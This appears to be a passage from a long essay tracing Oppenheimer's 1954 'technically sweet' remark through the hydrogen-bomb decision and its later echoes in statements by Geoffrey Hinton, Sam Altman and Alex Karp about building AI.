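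Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, signed the majority annex. They wanted an unconditional promise not to build the Super, which they said could become "a weapon of genocide". They argued that if the Russians built and used one, the American stock of atomic bombs would be enough for reprisals. They thought the United States could set an example that limited "the totality of war" by holding back.

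Fermi and Isidor Rabi, both Nobel laureates in physics, signed the minority annex. They called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted the American commitment not to develop it to depend on how other countries responded. They proposed that the president declare it wrong to begin such a programme and invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought the pledge would not need inspectors, because a country would have to test the weapon and others would probably detect the test.

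The committee therefore debated the hydrogen bomb before anyone knew how to make one, and it based its position mainly on the weapon's purpose and what it would do to the world. It thought an energetic programme would more likely than not succeed within five years. Technical doubts strengthened its position, but its moral case did not depend on them.

### An order without a design

The AEC's five commissioners split three to two against the Super. In their report to Truman, printed in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, they said that they could not finally resolve the question, although they ordinarily took full responsibility for decisions about new weapons. Truman referred the question to a committee of three: AEC chairman David Lilienthal, who opposed the Super; Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson, who favoured it; and Secretary of State Dean Acheson.

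Acheson had already heard Oppenheimer's case and rejected it. He asked an associate how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, said it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not. Acheson and the other two men took their recommendation to the president on 31 January 1950, and he approved it in seven minutes.

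Truman's decision to pursue the hydrogen bomb did not depend on a good design. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, told the 1954 board that there was "really no clear technical program" to follow at the time. He added that new calculations later showed how shaky the optimism of 1949 had been (*Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

Bethe (1989), in *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb*, an essay he wrote in 1954, explains what went wrong. The plan needed tritium, a scarcer form of hydrogen that ignites more easily, to ignite the deuterium fuel. Ulam and C. J. Everett rechecked calculations that Teller's group had made in 1946 and found that they were wrong and that the bomb would need an extraordinarily large amount of tritium. That summer Ulam and Fermi also found that the burning deuterium would probably go out.

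Reactors could make tritium only by making less plutonium for ordinary atomic bombs. Gordon Dean, the AEC's new chairman, told Congress in November that building one hydrogen bomb might mean giving up a hundred or more atomic ones. Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) stated that in August it was "still impossible to say" whether any such weapon was feasible or made economic sense. Ulam recalled that the bad news once drove Teller to tears.

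The laboratory carried on anyway. When Bethe visited in April 1950 and defended the GAC's advice, he met "almost universal hostility" and found everyone working at high speed. The staff kept up this effort after Ulam's results had made the whole programme doubtful, so a working design was not what drew them that year.

### What the new design changed

Teller and Ulam's report came thirteen months after Truman's order. By Bethe's account, it contained half of the new idea and Teller found the other half within a month. In June 1951 Oppenheimer hosted a meeting at Princeton of AEC commissioners, GAC members and weapons scientists. Teller was not on the list of speakers but insisted on speaking. He later said Oppenheimer "warmly supported" the new approach.

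Bethe thought the GAC needed little persuading, and he noted that it went beyond the laboratory's own recommendations in finding money for the work. The first device exploded twenty months after the report. The best evidence for Oppenheimer's remark is that the committee became a willing supporter within weeks, after resisting for a year and a half.

But a design can be sweet because it is beautiful or because it works, and either quality would have had the same effect on the GAC. In 1950 its members had a practical objection to using scarce tritium and scientists on a scheme that looked likely to fail. The new design removed that objection, but a clumsy design that worked might have done so too. It also made the Soviet threat more serious, because if the Americans could build the bomb, the Russians could too. Galison and Bernstein suggest that debate also died down because further open opposition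 had become futile.

In the remark, people see a design and then go ahead, but here they were already going ahead when they saw it. Los Alamos's theoretical division grew from 22 scientists to 35 during 1950, while its members looked for a way to carry out Truman's order. Bethe and Teller disagreed about how much this effort contributed to the breakthrough. Bethe's *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program* (1952) describes the breakthrough as a matter of accident and inspiration that nobody could have scheduled. Teller thought it followed naturally from the earlier work, which implied that a bigger effort would have produced it years sooner. Each view suited its holder, since Bethe was defending the pace of the programme and Teller had long complained about it.

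### How Fermi and Bethe came to work on it

Fermi changed his mind repeatedly. He recommended the Super in 1944, opposed it in 1945 and supported it again in 1947. When Conant worried about the booster in 1948, Fermi answered that it was unwise "to remain in ignorance of the possibilities". According to Lilienthal's diary, on the first day of the October 1949 discussion Fermi thought one must "explore it and do it", and that doing so left open whether to use it. Building the weapon first and deciding about its use later is close to the order in Oppenheimer's remark. The next day, however, Fermi signed the annex that called the weapon evil.

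After Truman's decision, Fermi went to Los Alamos to help. His work with Ulam in the summer of 1950 made the hydrogen bomb look less likely to work, so he had joined a project that was failing rather than technically sweet. His reasons are harder to establish than Bethe's. His comment in 1948 suggests that he thought it safer to know, and in the annex he signed with Rabi he had not promised restraint if the Soviet Union went ahead.

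Bethe gave his reasons at length, and some of them date from before he joined. In October 1949 he considered returning to Los Alamos full-time, but decided against it after talking to the physicist Victor Weisskopf about what a hydrogen bomb war would be like. They agreed that even a victory would not leave a world they wanted to preserve. In February 1950 he told the laboratory's director that developing the weapon was "morally wrong and unwise for our national security", and that he might reconsider if war broke out. He also campaigned in public for a pledge never to use the bomb first.

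War broke out in Korea in June, and that summer Bethe began consulting on the project. He later wrote that he had hoped to prove the weapon impossible, which would have protected both sides. The 1951 design ended that hope, but he stayed because, as he put it, "once one is engaged in a race, one clearly must endeavor to win it".

Bethe wrote this in 1954, when he was defending both Oppenheimer and Los Alamos, so he probably tidied his account somewhat. But in a letter of February 1950 he had already named war as a possible reason to work on the bomb, before there was a war and long before the design was technically sweet. He still called the bomb "a calamity" after helping to build it. He came closest to Oppenheimer's explanation when he said that he cooperated once there was "a sound technical program", but even that phrase is about whether the bomb would work.

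### Curiosity, fear and orders

Fear of a rival explains most about how both projects began. It brought Rotblat and Feynman to the atomic bomb, and it moved Truman to order work on the hydrogen bomb. The fear was not always well founded. Three days after Truman announced his decision, the AEC disclosed that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, was a Soviet spy. Alarm over what he might have revealed about the Super helped persuade Truman in March 1950 to order preparations for producing it. A 2025 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists points out that Fuchs could have given the Soviets only Teller's mistaken assumptions and unfinished calculations. But the physicist Herbert York, introducing Bethe's essay in 1988, wrote that the Soviets had begun their own hydrogen bomb programme by 1949 if not earlier. American restraint might not have prevented a Soviet hydrogen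 bomb, but this was never tested because nobody proposed the pledge that Fermi and Rabi wanted.

Truman's orders explain why work on the hydrogen bomb continued through 1950, when it was going badly. But scientists who were asked to work on it could refuse, and many did. Kenneth Ford, who joined as a young man, recalls in an essay published by the National Security Archive that hardly any senior scientists came full-time apart from Teller, John Wheeler and Lothar Nordheim. Feynman turned Wheeler down in 1951. Wheeler had appealed to him by putting the chance of war by September at 40 percent or more, and had not tried to tempt him with the new design, which was secret. Ford says he joined partly to follow Wheeler.

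Scientists were curious throughout the bomb projects, whether or not they had a sweet design. In October 1945 Norris Bradbury, Oppenheimer's successor at Los Alamos, told his staff that another test "might even be FUN". Ulam wrote that he had never felt it was immoral to calculate, and that it was better to find out whether a terrible possibility was real. Such curiosity can keep a project going after its original reason has gone, as Rotblat believed it did at Los Alamos in 1945, but it does not explain why a government funds one.

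The scientists' surviving explanations probably understate how much technical interest motivated them. Fear of Hitler or Stalin was a respectable motive, so a scientist who wanted to justify himself would mention it first. Few people had anything to gain by saying that they had worked on a weapon because it was interesting. Oppenheimer was unusual in offering the less flattering explanation under oath, although in 1954 it was also the safer one for him.

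## Geoffrey Hinton: from explanation to regret

Interviewers have been asking Geoffrey Hinton why he worked on AI since at least 2015, and since 2023 they have also asked whether he regrets it. His answers have changed, and they are easy to misread because two of the most repeated ones are in a reporter's words, not his.

Hinton is a British-born computer scientist who has worked since 1972 on neural networks, mathematical systems that learn skills by analysing data. Few researchers believed in them when he started. In 2012 he and two students in Toronto built one that learned to recognise objects in photographs, and Google bought their company for $44 million. He worked at Google until spring 2023, and in 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics.

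Hinton had already made a career decision on moral grounds in the 1980s. According to The New York Times (2023), he left Carnegie Mellon University for Canada because he was reluctant to take money from the Pentagon, which then funded most American AI research. He refused the funding but continued to work on neural networks in Canada.

### "Too sweet", 2015

For *The Doomsday Invention*, a 2015 New Yorker profile of Nick Bostrom, the reporter Raffi Khatchadourian followed Bostrom to a conference at the Royal Society in London, where Hinton gave the keynote speech. Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, had warned in his book *Superintelligence* that machines more intelligent than people might wipe them out. As the conference ended, Khatchadourian found Bostrom and Hinton talking among a crowd of researchers.

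Hinton said that he did not expect AI before 2070, and that he was "in the camp that is hopeless". He seems to have picked up the word from Bostrom, who had complained earlier that day that some people think controlling AI is hopeless, others think the problem will solve itself, and neither makes any effort. Bostrom asked whether Hinton meant that AI would not be a cause for good. Hinton said he thought political systems would use it "to terrorize people". He believed that agencies such as the US National Security Agency were already trying to abuse similar technology.

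Bostrom asked Hinton, "Then why are you doing the research?" Hinton replied that he could give "the usual arguments", but that in truth he found the prospect of discovery "too sweet". Khatchadourian noticed that Hinton smiled awkwardly.

Hinton did not mention Oppenheimer, but Khatchadourian called the word "sweet" an echo of him and quoted the 1954 sentence. The echo was probably deliberate, since Hinton later told The New York Times that he used to answer this kind of question by paraphrasing Oppenheimer. But Oppenheimer was talking about a design that physicists already had, whereas Hinton was attracted by what he might find. Hinton's answer is closer to the curiosity that Rotblat's colleagues gave as their reason for staying at Los Alamos.

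Hinton's answer is worded as a confession. He spoke only about himself, set aside the respectable arguments, and did not claim that sweetness was a good reason. But the word "too" leans towards an excuse, because it suggests an attraction he could not resist. He also did not change his conduct, and stayed at Google for more than seven years. Someone who heard the exchange in 2015 could fairly have called his answer a charming way of carrying on with the work.

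Khatchadourian then asked him whether anyone could control an AI. Hinton said that was like asking whether a child can control his parents, and that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. He has made the same argument in most of his public warnings since 2023. He already had the argument in 2015, and later changed his view of how soon it would matter.

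### The New York Times interview, 2023

Cade Metz, a technology reporter, interviewed Hinton at home in Toronto in late April 2023, shortly after Hinton had given Google notice. The New York Times published the article on 1 May. Near the end, Metz writes that when people used to ask Hinton how he could work on potentially dangerous technology, he would paraphrase Oppenheimer. Metz gives the paraphrase, which is the "technically sweet" clause almost word for word, and ends the article by writing that Hinton "does not say that anymore."

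The three versions connected with Hinton keep different parts of what Oppenheimer told the board.

| Part of the remark | Hinton to Bostrom, 2015 | Khatchadourian's quotation, 2015 | Hinton's paraphrase in The New York Times, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hedge | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| Going ahead | Kept as a motive, "too sweet" | Kept | Kept |
| Arguing later | Dropped | Kept | Dropped |
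| The atomic bomb | Dropped | Dropped, though he says Oppenheimer was speaking "of the bomb" | Dropped, though Metz says Oppenheimer led the work on it |

It is unclear from the article whether Hinton or Metz shortened the sentence. The shorter version suits a speaker who wants to close the subject. Asked how he can work on something dangerous, he can reply that this is what people do when they see a sweet design. If he added that they argue about it afterwards, the listener might ask when the argument will start.

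Hinton used to leave out the second half of Oppenheimer's sentence, about arguing over what to do only after the technical success, but it describes him in 2023 better than the half he quoted. His technology had succeeded, the success had frightened him, and that week he was starting to argue about what to do. He told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, an interview for the Spectator, that he had been shocked when a Google language model could explain why a joke was funny, and had concluded that digital intelligence might be better than the human kind. He told Metz that companies should not scale up their systems further until they understood whether they could control them.

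In Metz's account, Hinton used to cite the remark as an excuse. His version was about "you", meaning people in general, and he went on working after he said it. Dropping it looks like a step towards confession, since he apparently no longer accepted technical sweetness as a justification. But this reading depends on Metz's closing line, which summarises the change without quoting Hinton or giving a reason. Hinton may have come to think the remark was wrong or callous, or he may have stopped needing it because he had stopped doing the research.

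### The "normal excuse"

In the same interview Hinton said that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he had not. This replacement argument is a different defence from sweetness, which explains why he did the work. The replacement argument concerns only what difference he made, so someone who had built neural networks for money could use it equally well.

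Both explanations can be true, and one may even support the other, because a problem that is sweet to one researcher is probably sweet to his rivals. But a researcher who says the work was too sweet to resist admits a weakness and opens himself to blame, while one who says others would have done it admits nothing about himself.

In 2015 Hinton had put aside "the usual arguments" as less than the truth. In 2023 he gave up the motive he had called the truth and fell back on a stock argument, probably one of those he had put aside without listing. It was still an excuse, but he was unusually frank in calling it an excuse and a consolation, which told Metz that he did not think it settled the matter.

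### How much he regretted

Metz also wrote that "a part of him, he said, now regrets his life's work". This is also Metz's summary, and Hinton disputed it almost immediately.

Lazarus met Hinton in London ten minutes after the Times reported that he was leaving Google, and asked whether he regretted his work. "I don't really have regrets," Hinton said. He mentioned the "standard excuse" that somebody else would have done it, then added that until very recently the benefits had looked great and certain, and the risks distant and uncertain. The decision might have turned out to be unfortunate, he said, "but it was a wise decision at the time". This is a justification, because he claims he chose correctly given what he knew.

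Two days after the article, Hinton spoke at EmTech Digital, MIT Technology Review's conference. A blog post by paserbyp (2023) reproduces his answers. Asked about regrets, he said the Times reporter had tried very hard to get him to say he had some. He eventually said "maybe I had slight regrets", which he said was reported as "I had regrets". He thought it had been perfectly reasonable to study neural networks in the 1970s and 1980s, when nobody could foresee the present stage of AI.

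The Times had been fairly careful, since "a part of him" is close to "slight". Other outlets were less careful. On the same day, Fortune (2023) reported that Hinton "regrets the work he has devoted his life to". By the end of the month, the Times's own podcast had an episode called *The Godfather of A.I. Has Some Regrets* (2023). The popular story that Hinton repented therefore starts with a concession he made under pressure and withdrew within days.

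### Why he left Google

The story of Hinton's repentance also depends on his resignation from Google, which many people took as a protest. Hinton corrected this on Twitter the day Metz's article was published, in a post reproduced by the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction. He wrote that Metz implied he had left to criticise Google, but that he had actually left to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company, which had "acted very responsibly". He later wrote that he might have overreacted and was "just correcting a nuance".

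He has also said repeatedly that he was ready to retire. He gave Lazarus three reasons for leaving: at 75 he was finding technical work harder, he wanted to be able to praise Google credibly, and he wanted to avoid the self-censorship that comes with working for any organisation. He put it more strongly in a December 2025 interview with the Chinese technology publisher TMTPost. According to the transcript in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he had always planned to retire at 75 and "was leaving Google anyway", but timed his departure so that he could speak freely to the Times.

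Hinton was about to stop research anyway, so resigning did not require him to give up technically sweet work. This makes his resignation weaker evidence that he changed his mind. What he has done since is better evidence, because he could have retired quietly but has instead spent more than three years warning governments and the public, at an age when he says he is too old for original research.

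### Two kinds of regret

Hinton gave a more careful answer when he won the Nobel Prize in October 2024. A reporter asked whether he regretted helping to lay the foundations of modern AI. As Firstpost quotes him, he described two kinds of regret: guilt over something you should not have done, and regret over something you would do again in similar circumstances, although it may not end well. He said he had the second kind and that "in the same circumstances, I'd do the same again," but he worried that systems more intelligent than people would eventually take control.

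Firstpost took this to mean that he lives with a certain regret, while The Independent's *Nobel Prize in Physics awarded to ‘godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton* used some of the same words to show that he was proud of his work. Both readings are possible because the second kind of regret is about an outcome, so Hinton can feel it while believing that he did nothing wrong. By the tests for the four uses, his statement is neither a confession nor an excuse, because he still says that he decided well.

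In December 2025 an interviewer for TMTPost asked Hinton whether he regretted pushing AI into such a dangerous situation. He made the same distinction but defined guilt more narrowly, as requiring that "you knew it was wrong" when you did it. He said he had thought AI would be mainly good and had not been very aware of the risks. He also repeated the replacement argument, this time estimating the delay. He said science would have waited a long time without Newton or Einstein, but without him "things might have been delayed a week or two", so he did not feel "that guilty".

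Hinton says both that he did nothing wrong and that what he did made little difference. The second defence is unnecessary if the first is true, and perhaps he offers both because neither entirely satisfies him. He no longer calls the second an excuse.

His claim that he was unaware of the risks is convincing for the years before he joined Google. In a 2025 interview, transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that the neural networks of 20 or 30 years earlier were so primitive that worrying about them becoming smarter than people seemed silly. The claim is less convincing for his years at Google. In 2015 he told Bostrom that he expected governments to terrorise people with AI and thought that the abuse had begun. This does not fit his later account, in which the benefits were certain and the risks distant. Statements made at the time deserve more weight than recollections, as with Oppenheimer's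 letter to Conant. Expecting misuse does not mean believing that the research is wrong. Hinton may have thought that the benefits were larger, but he talked about sweetness when Bostrom gave him the chance to say so.

His two kinds of regret also leave out the common wrong of carrying on without asking whether one should. Feynman accused himself of this over his work at Los Alamos. Hinton came close to accusing himself of it in an interview recorded in Stockholm on 6 December 2024, published as Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*. Asked what he could have done differently in his career, he said he would like to have been concerned about the existential threat sooner. He had always thought that "superintelligence was a long way off and we could worry about it later", and that the problem for now was to make the machines more intelligent.

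Hinton did not mention Oppenheimer, but he was describing the part of the 1954 remark that his paraphrase left out, since he had built first and put off the argument. This is the closest he has come to a confession in his own recorded words. He speaks about himself and the past, he does not defend the delay, and his conduct has changed. But he admits to postponing a question, which he could have done as easily on a dull project as on a technically sweet one.

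### Hinton on the comparison with Oppenheimer

Hinton directly addressed the comparison with Oppenheimer on the podcast Tech Stuff in February 2025. In the transcript of Tech Stuff's *The Story* (2025), the host brings up Oppenheimer in connection with the Nobel Prize, which Oppenheimer never won. Hinton replies that journalists like to ask how he would compare himself with Oppenheimer, and gives two differences. He says Oppenheimer was crucial to the atomic bomb, while "a bunch of us" developed AI and it would have happened without Hinton. He also says atomic bombs are good only for destruction, while most uses of AI are very good.

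Hinton concluded that companies and countries will develop AI because it is so useful, whereas "there was a possibility of not developing the H bomb". The hydrogen bomb was the weapon that Oppenheimer had called technically sweet, and he told the board that once the design was good enough, nobody could argue about making it. Hinton thinks that people could have refused to make it, because it had no use except as a weapon.

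By 2025, Hinton was explaining AI development by the demand for AI and no longer by the attraction that he had given as the true reason in 2015. His new explanation amounts to a claim that development is inevitable, and this limits what he warns against. He told the podcast that stopping AI development might be rational but that he saw no hope of it, so he was asking people to develop AI as safely as they could. He had said much the same in May 2023. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* quotes him telling the EmTech audience that development was "just inevitable in the capitalist system" or with countries competing.

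### What drives researchers and companies

Hinton returned to the old explanation when he talked about the profession as a whole. In *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame* (Rogelberg, 2026), he said that company owners are driven by short-term profits, while researchers work on problems that make them curious. He said it was "not like we start off with the same goal" for the future of humanity. Researchers have "little goals", such as getting a computer to recognise things in images or generate convincing videos. Fortune published the article in March 2026, but an earlier version appeared in August 2025, so the comments are probably from that summer.

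Hinton's description resembles Oppenheimer's but leaves out the beauty of the design. Each researcher solves a small, interesting problem, and the solutions add up to a dangerous machine that nobody saw as a single sweet design. That makes it harder to say when anyone should have stopped to argue, because no single step looks like a decision to build the machine. Hinton includes himself by saying "we", and he offers the description as a criticism of how the field works. Of all his statements about motive, this one is the closest to a warning.

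He still feels the attraction. When TMTPost asked what a young AI researcher should do today, he recommended working on safety. He then said that, in terms of intellectual curiosity, it would be exciting to look for another idea as important as the Transformer, the network design that made large language models much easier to train. Such a discovery could speed up the development of the machines he fears.

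His conduct in 2026 is nevertheless consistent with giving a warning. On 16 September he addressed a briefing on AI for US senators (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). In October he joined 400 scientists who called for a global body to contain AI (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). He has moved somewhat beyond asking only for more safety research.

In early November he also went further in what he said about the past. TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off never developing* quotes him in its headline, and Georgia Arseniou (2026) reported the same view for the Greek news site iefimerida. This is a stronger statement about AI than the one Metz summarised in 2023, but not a stronger one about himself. He said "we" and "might", and he can think humanity made a mistake while still believing, as he said in 2024 and 2025, that he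 would do the same again.

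## Sam Altman, Alex Karp and other executives

Over a meal in 2019, four years before Cade Metz interviewed Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI paraphrased Oppenheimer to him, saying that "technology happens because it is possible." Altman was paraphrasing a different text from the 1954 "technically sweet" remark and making a different claim. Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, quoted the 1954 remark at greater length than Hinton in a 2023 essay in favour of building AI weapons.

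### Altman's sentence

Altman met Metz days after Microsoft pledged to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. In Metz's profile, which the NZ Herald (2023) reprinted from The New York Times, Altman compares OpenAI to the Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort to build an atomic bomb, and calls that project "the level of ambition we aspire to". He also points out that he and Oppenheimer share a birthday, 22 April.

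The Times published the profile at the end of March 2023. By then OpenAI had released ChatGPT and its more powerful successor, GPT-4. More than 1,000 people had just signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause for six months. Altman had been talking about a distant prospect, but most readers read his sentence as a comment on products they could already use.

Business Insider, in *Sam Altman compared the scale of OpenAI with the Manhattan Project* (2023), traced the paraphrase to a 1945 speech in which Oppenheimer justified the bombs as a necessary expansion of human knowledge. This is almost certainly his farewell speech at Los Alamos, where he called the work "an organic necessity" and said "you cannot stop such a thing". Altman's sentence is much closer to the second phrase than to the 1954 remark, whose two main ideas, a beautiful design and a postponed argument, he did not mention.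 Fox Business, in *Tech giant Sam Altman compares powerful AI research to dawn of nuclear warfare* (2023), also reported that Altman was paraphrasing Oppenheimer, but did not name a text.

Altman's version is simpler than the speech, in which Oppenheimer at least attributed the work to scientists' beliefs. Altman mentioned neither scientists nor their beliefs, leaving listeners nobody to argue with. He also left out Oppenheimer's reminder that scientists "are men, too", with obligations to everyone else.

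Taken literally, the sentence does not fit the hydrogen bomb, which the United States was pursuing before anyone knew whether it was possible. It does not fit OpenAI in 2019 either, because the possibility of building AI was not enough and the company also needed a billion dollars from Microsoft.

A more defensible version of Altman's claim is that somebody will sooner or later build whatever is both possible and useful. By joining the work or refusing to, a person can still affect when it is built, who builds it and how careful they are. To conclude that his own work made no difference, Altman would also need to argue that someone else would have done the same in his place. But he hopes to match the Manhattan Project, so he presumably thinks his company matters a great deal.

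### "Am I doing something good?"

In the same conversation, Altman expressed doubt. Metz writes that Altman expected AGI to bring unprecedented wealth but worried that his company's technology could spread disinformation, undercut the job market or even destroy the world. "I try to be upfront," Altman said. "Am I doing something good? Or really bad?"

This question is hard to reconcile with the claim that technology happens because it is possible. If AGI is coming anyway, Altman is mostly not responsible for the good or harm it does, and he has little reason to ask. Asking seriously assumes that his choices make a difference, in which case possibility alone does not explain what OpenAI builds. He may have been drawn to both ideas without trying to resolve the conflict. Kelly Sims, an investor who had advised OpenAI, told the Times that in a single conversation Altman "is both sides of the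 debate club".

When he asked the question, Altman was unsure how the work would turn out. He did not say that he had a poor motive for doing it, and OpenAI went on to build larger systems despite his doubt.

Altman published a more careful version of his view on OpenAI's blog in February 2023. He wrote that AGI would bring a "serious risk of misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption". But because its benefits were so great, he did not think it "possible or desirable for society to stop its development forever", and he wrote that society and the developers had to work out how to get it right.

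This passage contains two defences. "Possible" repeats the inevitability claim of 2019, while "desirable" justifies going ahead as the better choice. Only the second depends on how large the benefits are. Great benefits might also make AGI harder to stop, because more people would want it, but they would not make it impossible to stop.

The word "forever" also makes the claim weaker than it looks. Someone can agree that society cannot stop AGI forever and still think it can pause development for a year, or until better safeguards exist. The open letter of March 2023 asked for a six-month pause, so Altman's February argument, even if correct, is not a reason to refuse.

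Of the four uses, Altman's 2019 sentence is the closest to an excuse, because it makes it seem that the work would have happened without him. But in Metz's account he was boasting, at least a little, and his comparison with the Manhattan Project sounds somewhat like an endorsement.

Some later writers have misattributed the sentence. House of Beautiful Business' *Beauty and the Bomb* attributes "Technology happens because it is possible" to Oppenheimer and notes that he and Altman share a birthday. In a 2025 Guardian article, *Human-level AI is not inevitable*, the journalist Garrison Lovely correctly attributed it to Altman, writing that he was "consciously paraphrasing" Oppenheimer and that the idea was a Silicon Valley mantra.

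The misattribution matters because it makes Oppenheimer look like a witness for inevitability, which he did not claim in the 1954 remark.

### Karp's essay on AI weapons

Karp co-founded Palantir, which makes data analysis software for businesses and for American and allied defence and intelligence agencies. He has a law degree and a doctorate in social theory, and did not train as an AI researcher. Karp (2023) published his essay "Our Oppenheimer Moment" in The New York Times in July, the month Christopher Nolan's film about Oppenheimer came out.

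Karp begins with Oppenheimer's appointment to lead the Los Alamos laboratory and writes that Oppenheimer "had a bias toward action and inquiry." He then quotes the remark, including the parts about going ahead and arguing only after the technical success, and the sentence about the atomic bomb. Hinton and Altman gave their listeners much less of it.

Like other writers, Karp leaves out the hedge. He also leaves out the question Oppenheimer was trying to answer, which was about the 1949 report. Without that question, and straight after a paragraph about Los Alamos, the remark reads as a description of how Oppenheimer ran the wartime laboratory. Karp does not mention the hydrogen bomb.

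That omission makes "a bias toward action" a strange description, because Karp is quoting a man who was under suspicion for holding a weapon back. The remark also contains nothing about inquiry. Oppenheimer said that people "go ahead and do it", and the only questions he mentioned come afterwards.

The word "bias" also turns Oppenheimer's description of a tendency into praise, because managers usually look for a bias toward action.

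Karp next says that Oppenheimer's feelings "would shift" after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and quotes a 1947 lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which Oppenheimer said that the physicists "have known sin". Oppenheimer called the far larger hydrogen bomb "technically sweet" in 1954, seven years after that lecture, although Karp's account suggests that the enthusiasm came before the remorse. The remark therefore cannot be the view of a man who had not yet faced what he had done.

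This order of events matters for Karp's argument. Oppenheimer's response to the Teller–Ulam design, four years after the 1947 lecture, suggests that remorse had not changed how he reacted to a beautiful weapon design, or had not changed it enough. The lecture may therefore give little reassurance that scientists learn from what they have built.

### Why Karp thinks AI should go ahead

After the two quotations, Karp says that computing has reached "a similar crossroads", where society must choose between reining in or halting the most advanced AI and allowing freer experimentation with it. He grants that nobody fully understands how large language models work, and that fears about them "are not unjustified", partly because AI software can enable lethal weapons, but he calls the suggestion to halt development "misguided".

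His main reason is that adversaries will not stop for what he calls "theatrical debates" over technologies with military uses, and he writes that an arms race "has begun". He draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who held that the power to hurt gives a country bargaining power. He argues that democracies need a credible threat of force, which he says will depend on software in this century.

Karp's case for going ahead is a race argument that does not depend on Oppenheimer's remark. It rests almost entirely on competition with adversaries, apart from his suspicion of Silicon Valley elites, who he says praised software for years and now want to pause it. He never argues that anyone should build AI weapons because the designs are elegant. He comes closest to Oppenheimer's kind of admiration when he calls GPT-4's solution to a puzzle about stacking a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and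 a nail "a stunning feat" of common sense. He uses the example to explain why people feel both wonder and fear.

Karp quoted Oppenheimer's more famous explanation, the "technically sweet" remark, which is about the attraction of the work. Oppenheimer's other explanation to the board, about keeping the weapon out of enemy hands, would have suited Karp better.

Karp ends with Einstein and Szilard's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt, which called for quick action on atomic energy, and says that AI should prompt "swift action now". He does not mention Szilard's 1945 petition. Szilard's career illustrates both the case for acting quickly against a dangerous rival and how little influence a weapon's originators may have over it afterwards.

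Karp also complains that many Silicon Valley engineers will write software that places advertisements but "will not build software for the U.S. Marines". Employees at Google and Microsoft protested against military contracts in 2018 and 2019, and Google did not renew one of its contracts. These refusals count against treating Oppenheimer's remark as a law of behaviour, since they show that people can turn down technically interesting work because of what it is for.

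Karp thinks adversaries will certainly build AI weapons but Americans might fail to, so he does not see the weapons as inevitable in Altman's sense. His essay urges Americans to choose to build them, and he accepts some limits as part of that choice. He wants rules and technical barriers that restrict how far AI programs can connect themselves to electrical grids, defence networks and air traffic control, so that the machine "remains subordinate to its creator". On this point he departs from Oppenheimer's remark, because he is arguing about what to do with the technology before it is finished.

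Karp acknowledges that his company, Palantir Technologies, "has a stake in this debate". Its software helps agencies select targets and plan missions, and he says it would have no value to them if it could not help to eliminate an enemy. He considers Palantir fortunate that its interests and those of the United States "are fundamentally aligned".

Karp's commercial interest does not make his argument wrong, and he deserves some credit for disclosing it. But an outsider would want to check his claim that the company's interest aligns with the country's. If adversaries are as close behind as he says, both gain from building faster, but the company gains even if they are not.

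Karp's essay is an endorsement by the tests for the four uses. He presents Oppenheimer's readiness to go ahead as a strength, applies it to the future, and wants the work to speed up. The quotation about sin complicates this a little because it is an admission that the work did moral harm, but Karp does not treat that harm as a reason against building.

### The remark in *The Technological Republic*

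Karp and Nicholas Zamiska, Palantir's head of corporate affairs, used the passage again in *The Technological Republic* (2025). The book expands the essay into an argument that the software industry has a duty to help the American state.

The second chapter begins with the same account of Oppenheimer, including the "bias toward action and inquiry". This time the authors quote only the clause about going ahead. They paraphrase the rest, writing that building came first and that "debates about what to do with one's creation could follow". "Could follow" is gentler than Oppenheimer's "only after", because it means only that the argument may come later. They also omit the sentence about the atomic bomb and say only that he "once told a government panel" this, so a reader cannot tell what he was being asked.

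They also say that an "insatiable desire simply to make things work" was present throughout Oppenheimer's life. This is an odd claim about a theoretical physicist who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949.

In the essay, Karp wrote that "some argue" advanced AI may threaten or supersede humanity. In another small change, the book drops "some argue" and states directly that AI may do so, but the book is no more cautious about building it.

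The book is less comfortable with the remark than the essay was, because it mainly criticizes people who build without asking why. According to the preface, the rallying cry of a generation of founders was simply to build, and "Few asked what needed to be built, and why." *Palantir CEO talks morals* (2025), a review from the University of Technology Sydney, quotes the book's criticism of companies that build things "simply because they can, untethered from a more fundamental purpose". Altman's sentence amounts to building something because you can, and Oppenheimer's is close to that.

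In the same chapter, Karp and Zamiska quote the physicist Percy Bridgman, who taught Oppenheimer at Harvard and said that scientists are not responsible for the facts of nature and that finding them involves "no sin". They call this attitude amoral and say that many young engineers still hold it. But Oppenheimer's "technically sweet" remark was about making things rather than finding facts, and people who make dangerous things bear more responsibility. By the standard Karp and Zamiska apply to Bridgman, the remark should have troubled them more than it did.

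They might reply that the desire to build is good as long as a government directs it. That would explain why they admire Los Alamos and despise photo-sharing apps, although engineers may have enjoyed building both. But it would also mean that only the purpose justifies the work, and that the remark merely describes an enthusiasm that a government can use.

Karp and Zamiska left the remark out of an adapted excerpt they published in The Free Press in February 2025. The excerpt begins with the first atomic test and describes Oppenheimer as reportedly wondering whether so destructive a weapon might bring lasting peace. Karp and Zamiska say that adversaries will develop battlefield software "whether or not we do", and that the question is "not whether" a new generation of autonomous weapons will be built. They call for a new Manhattan Project and complain that the Defense Department asked for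 only $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, about 0.2 percent of its proposed budget. Palantir could expect to benefit if that share rose.

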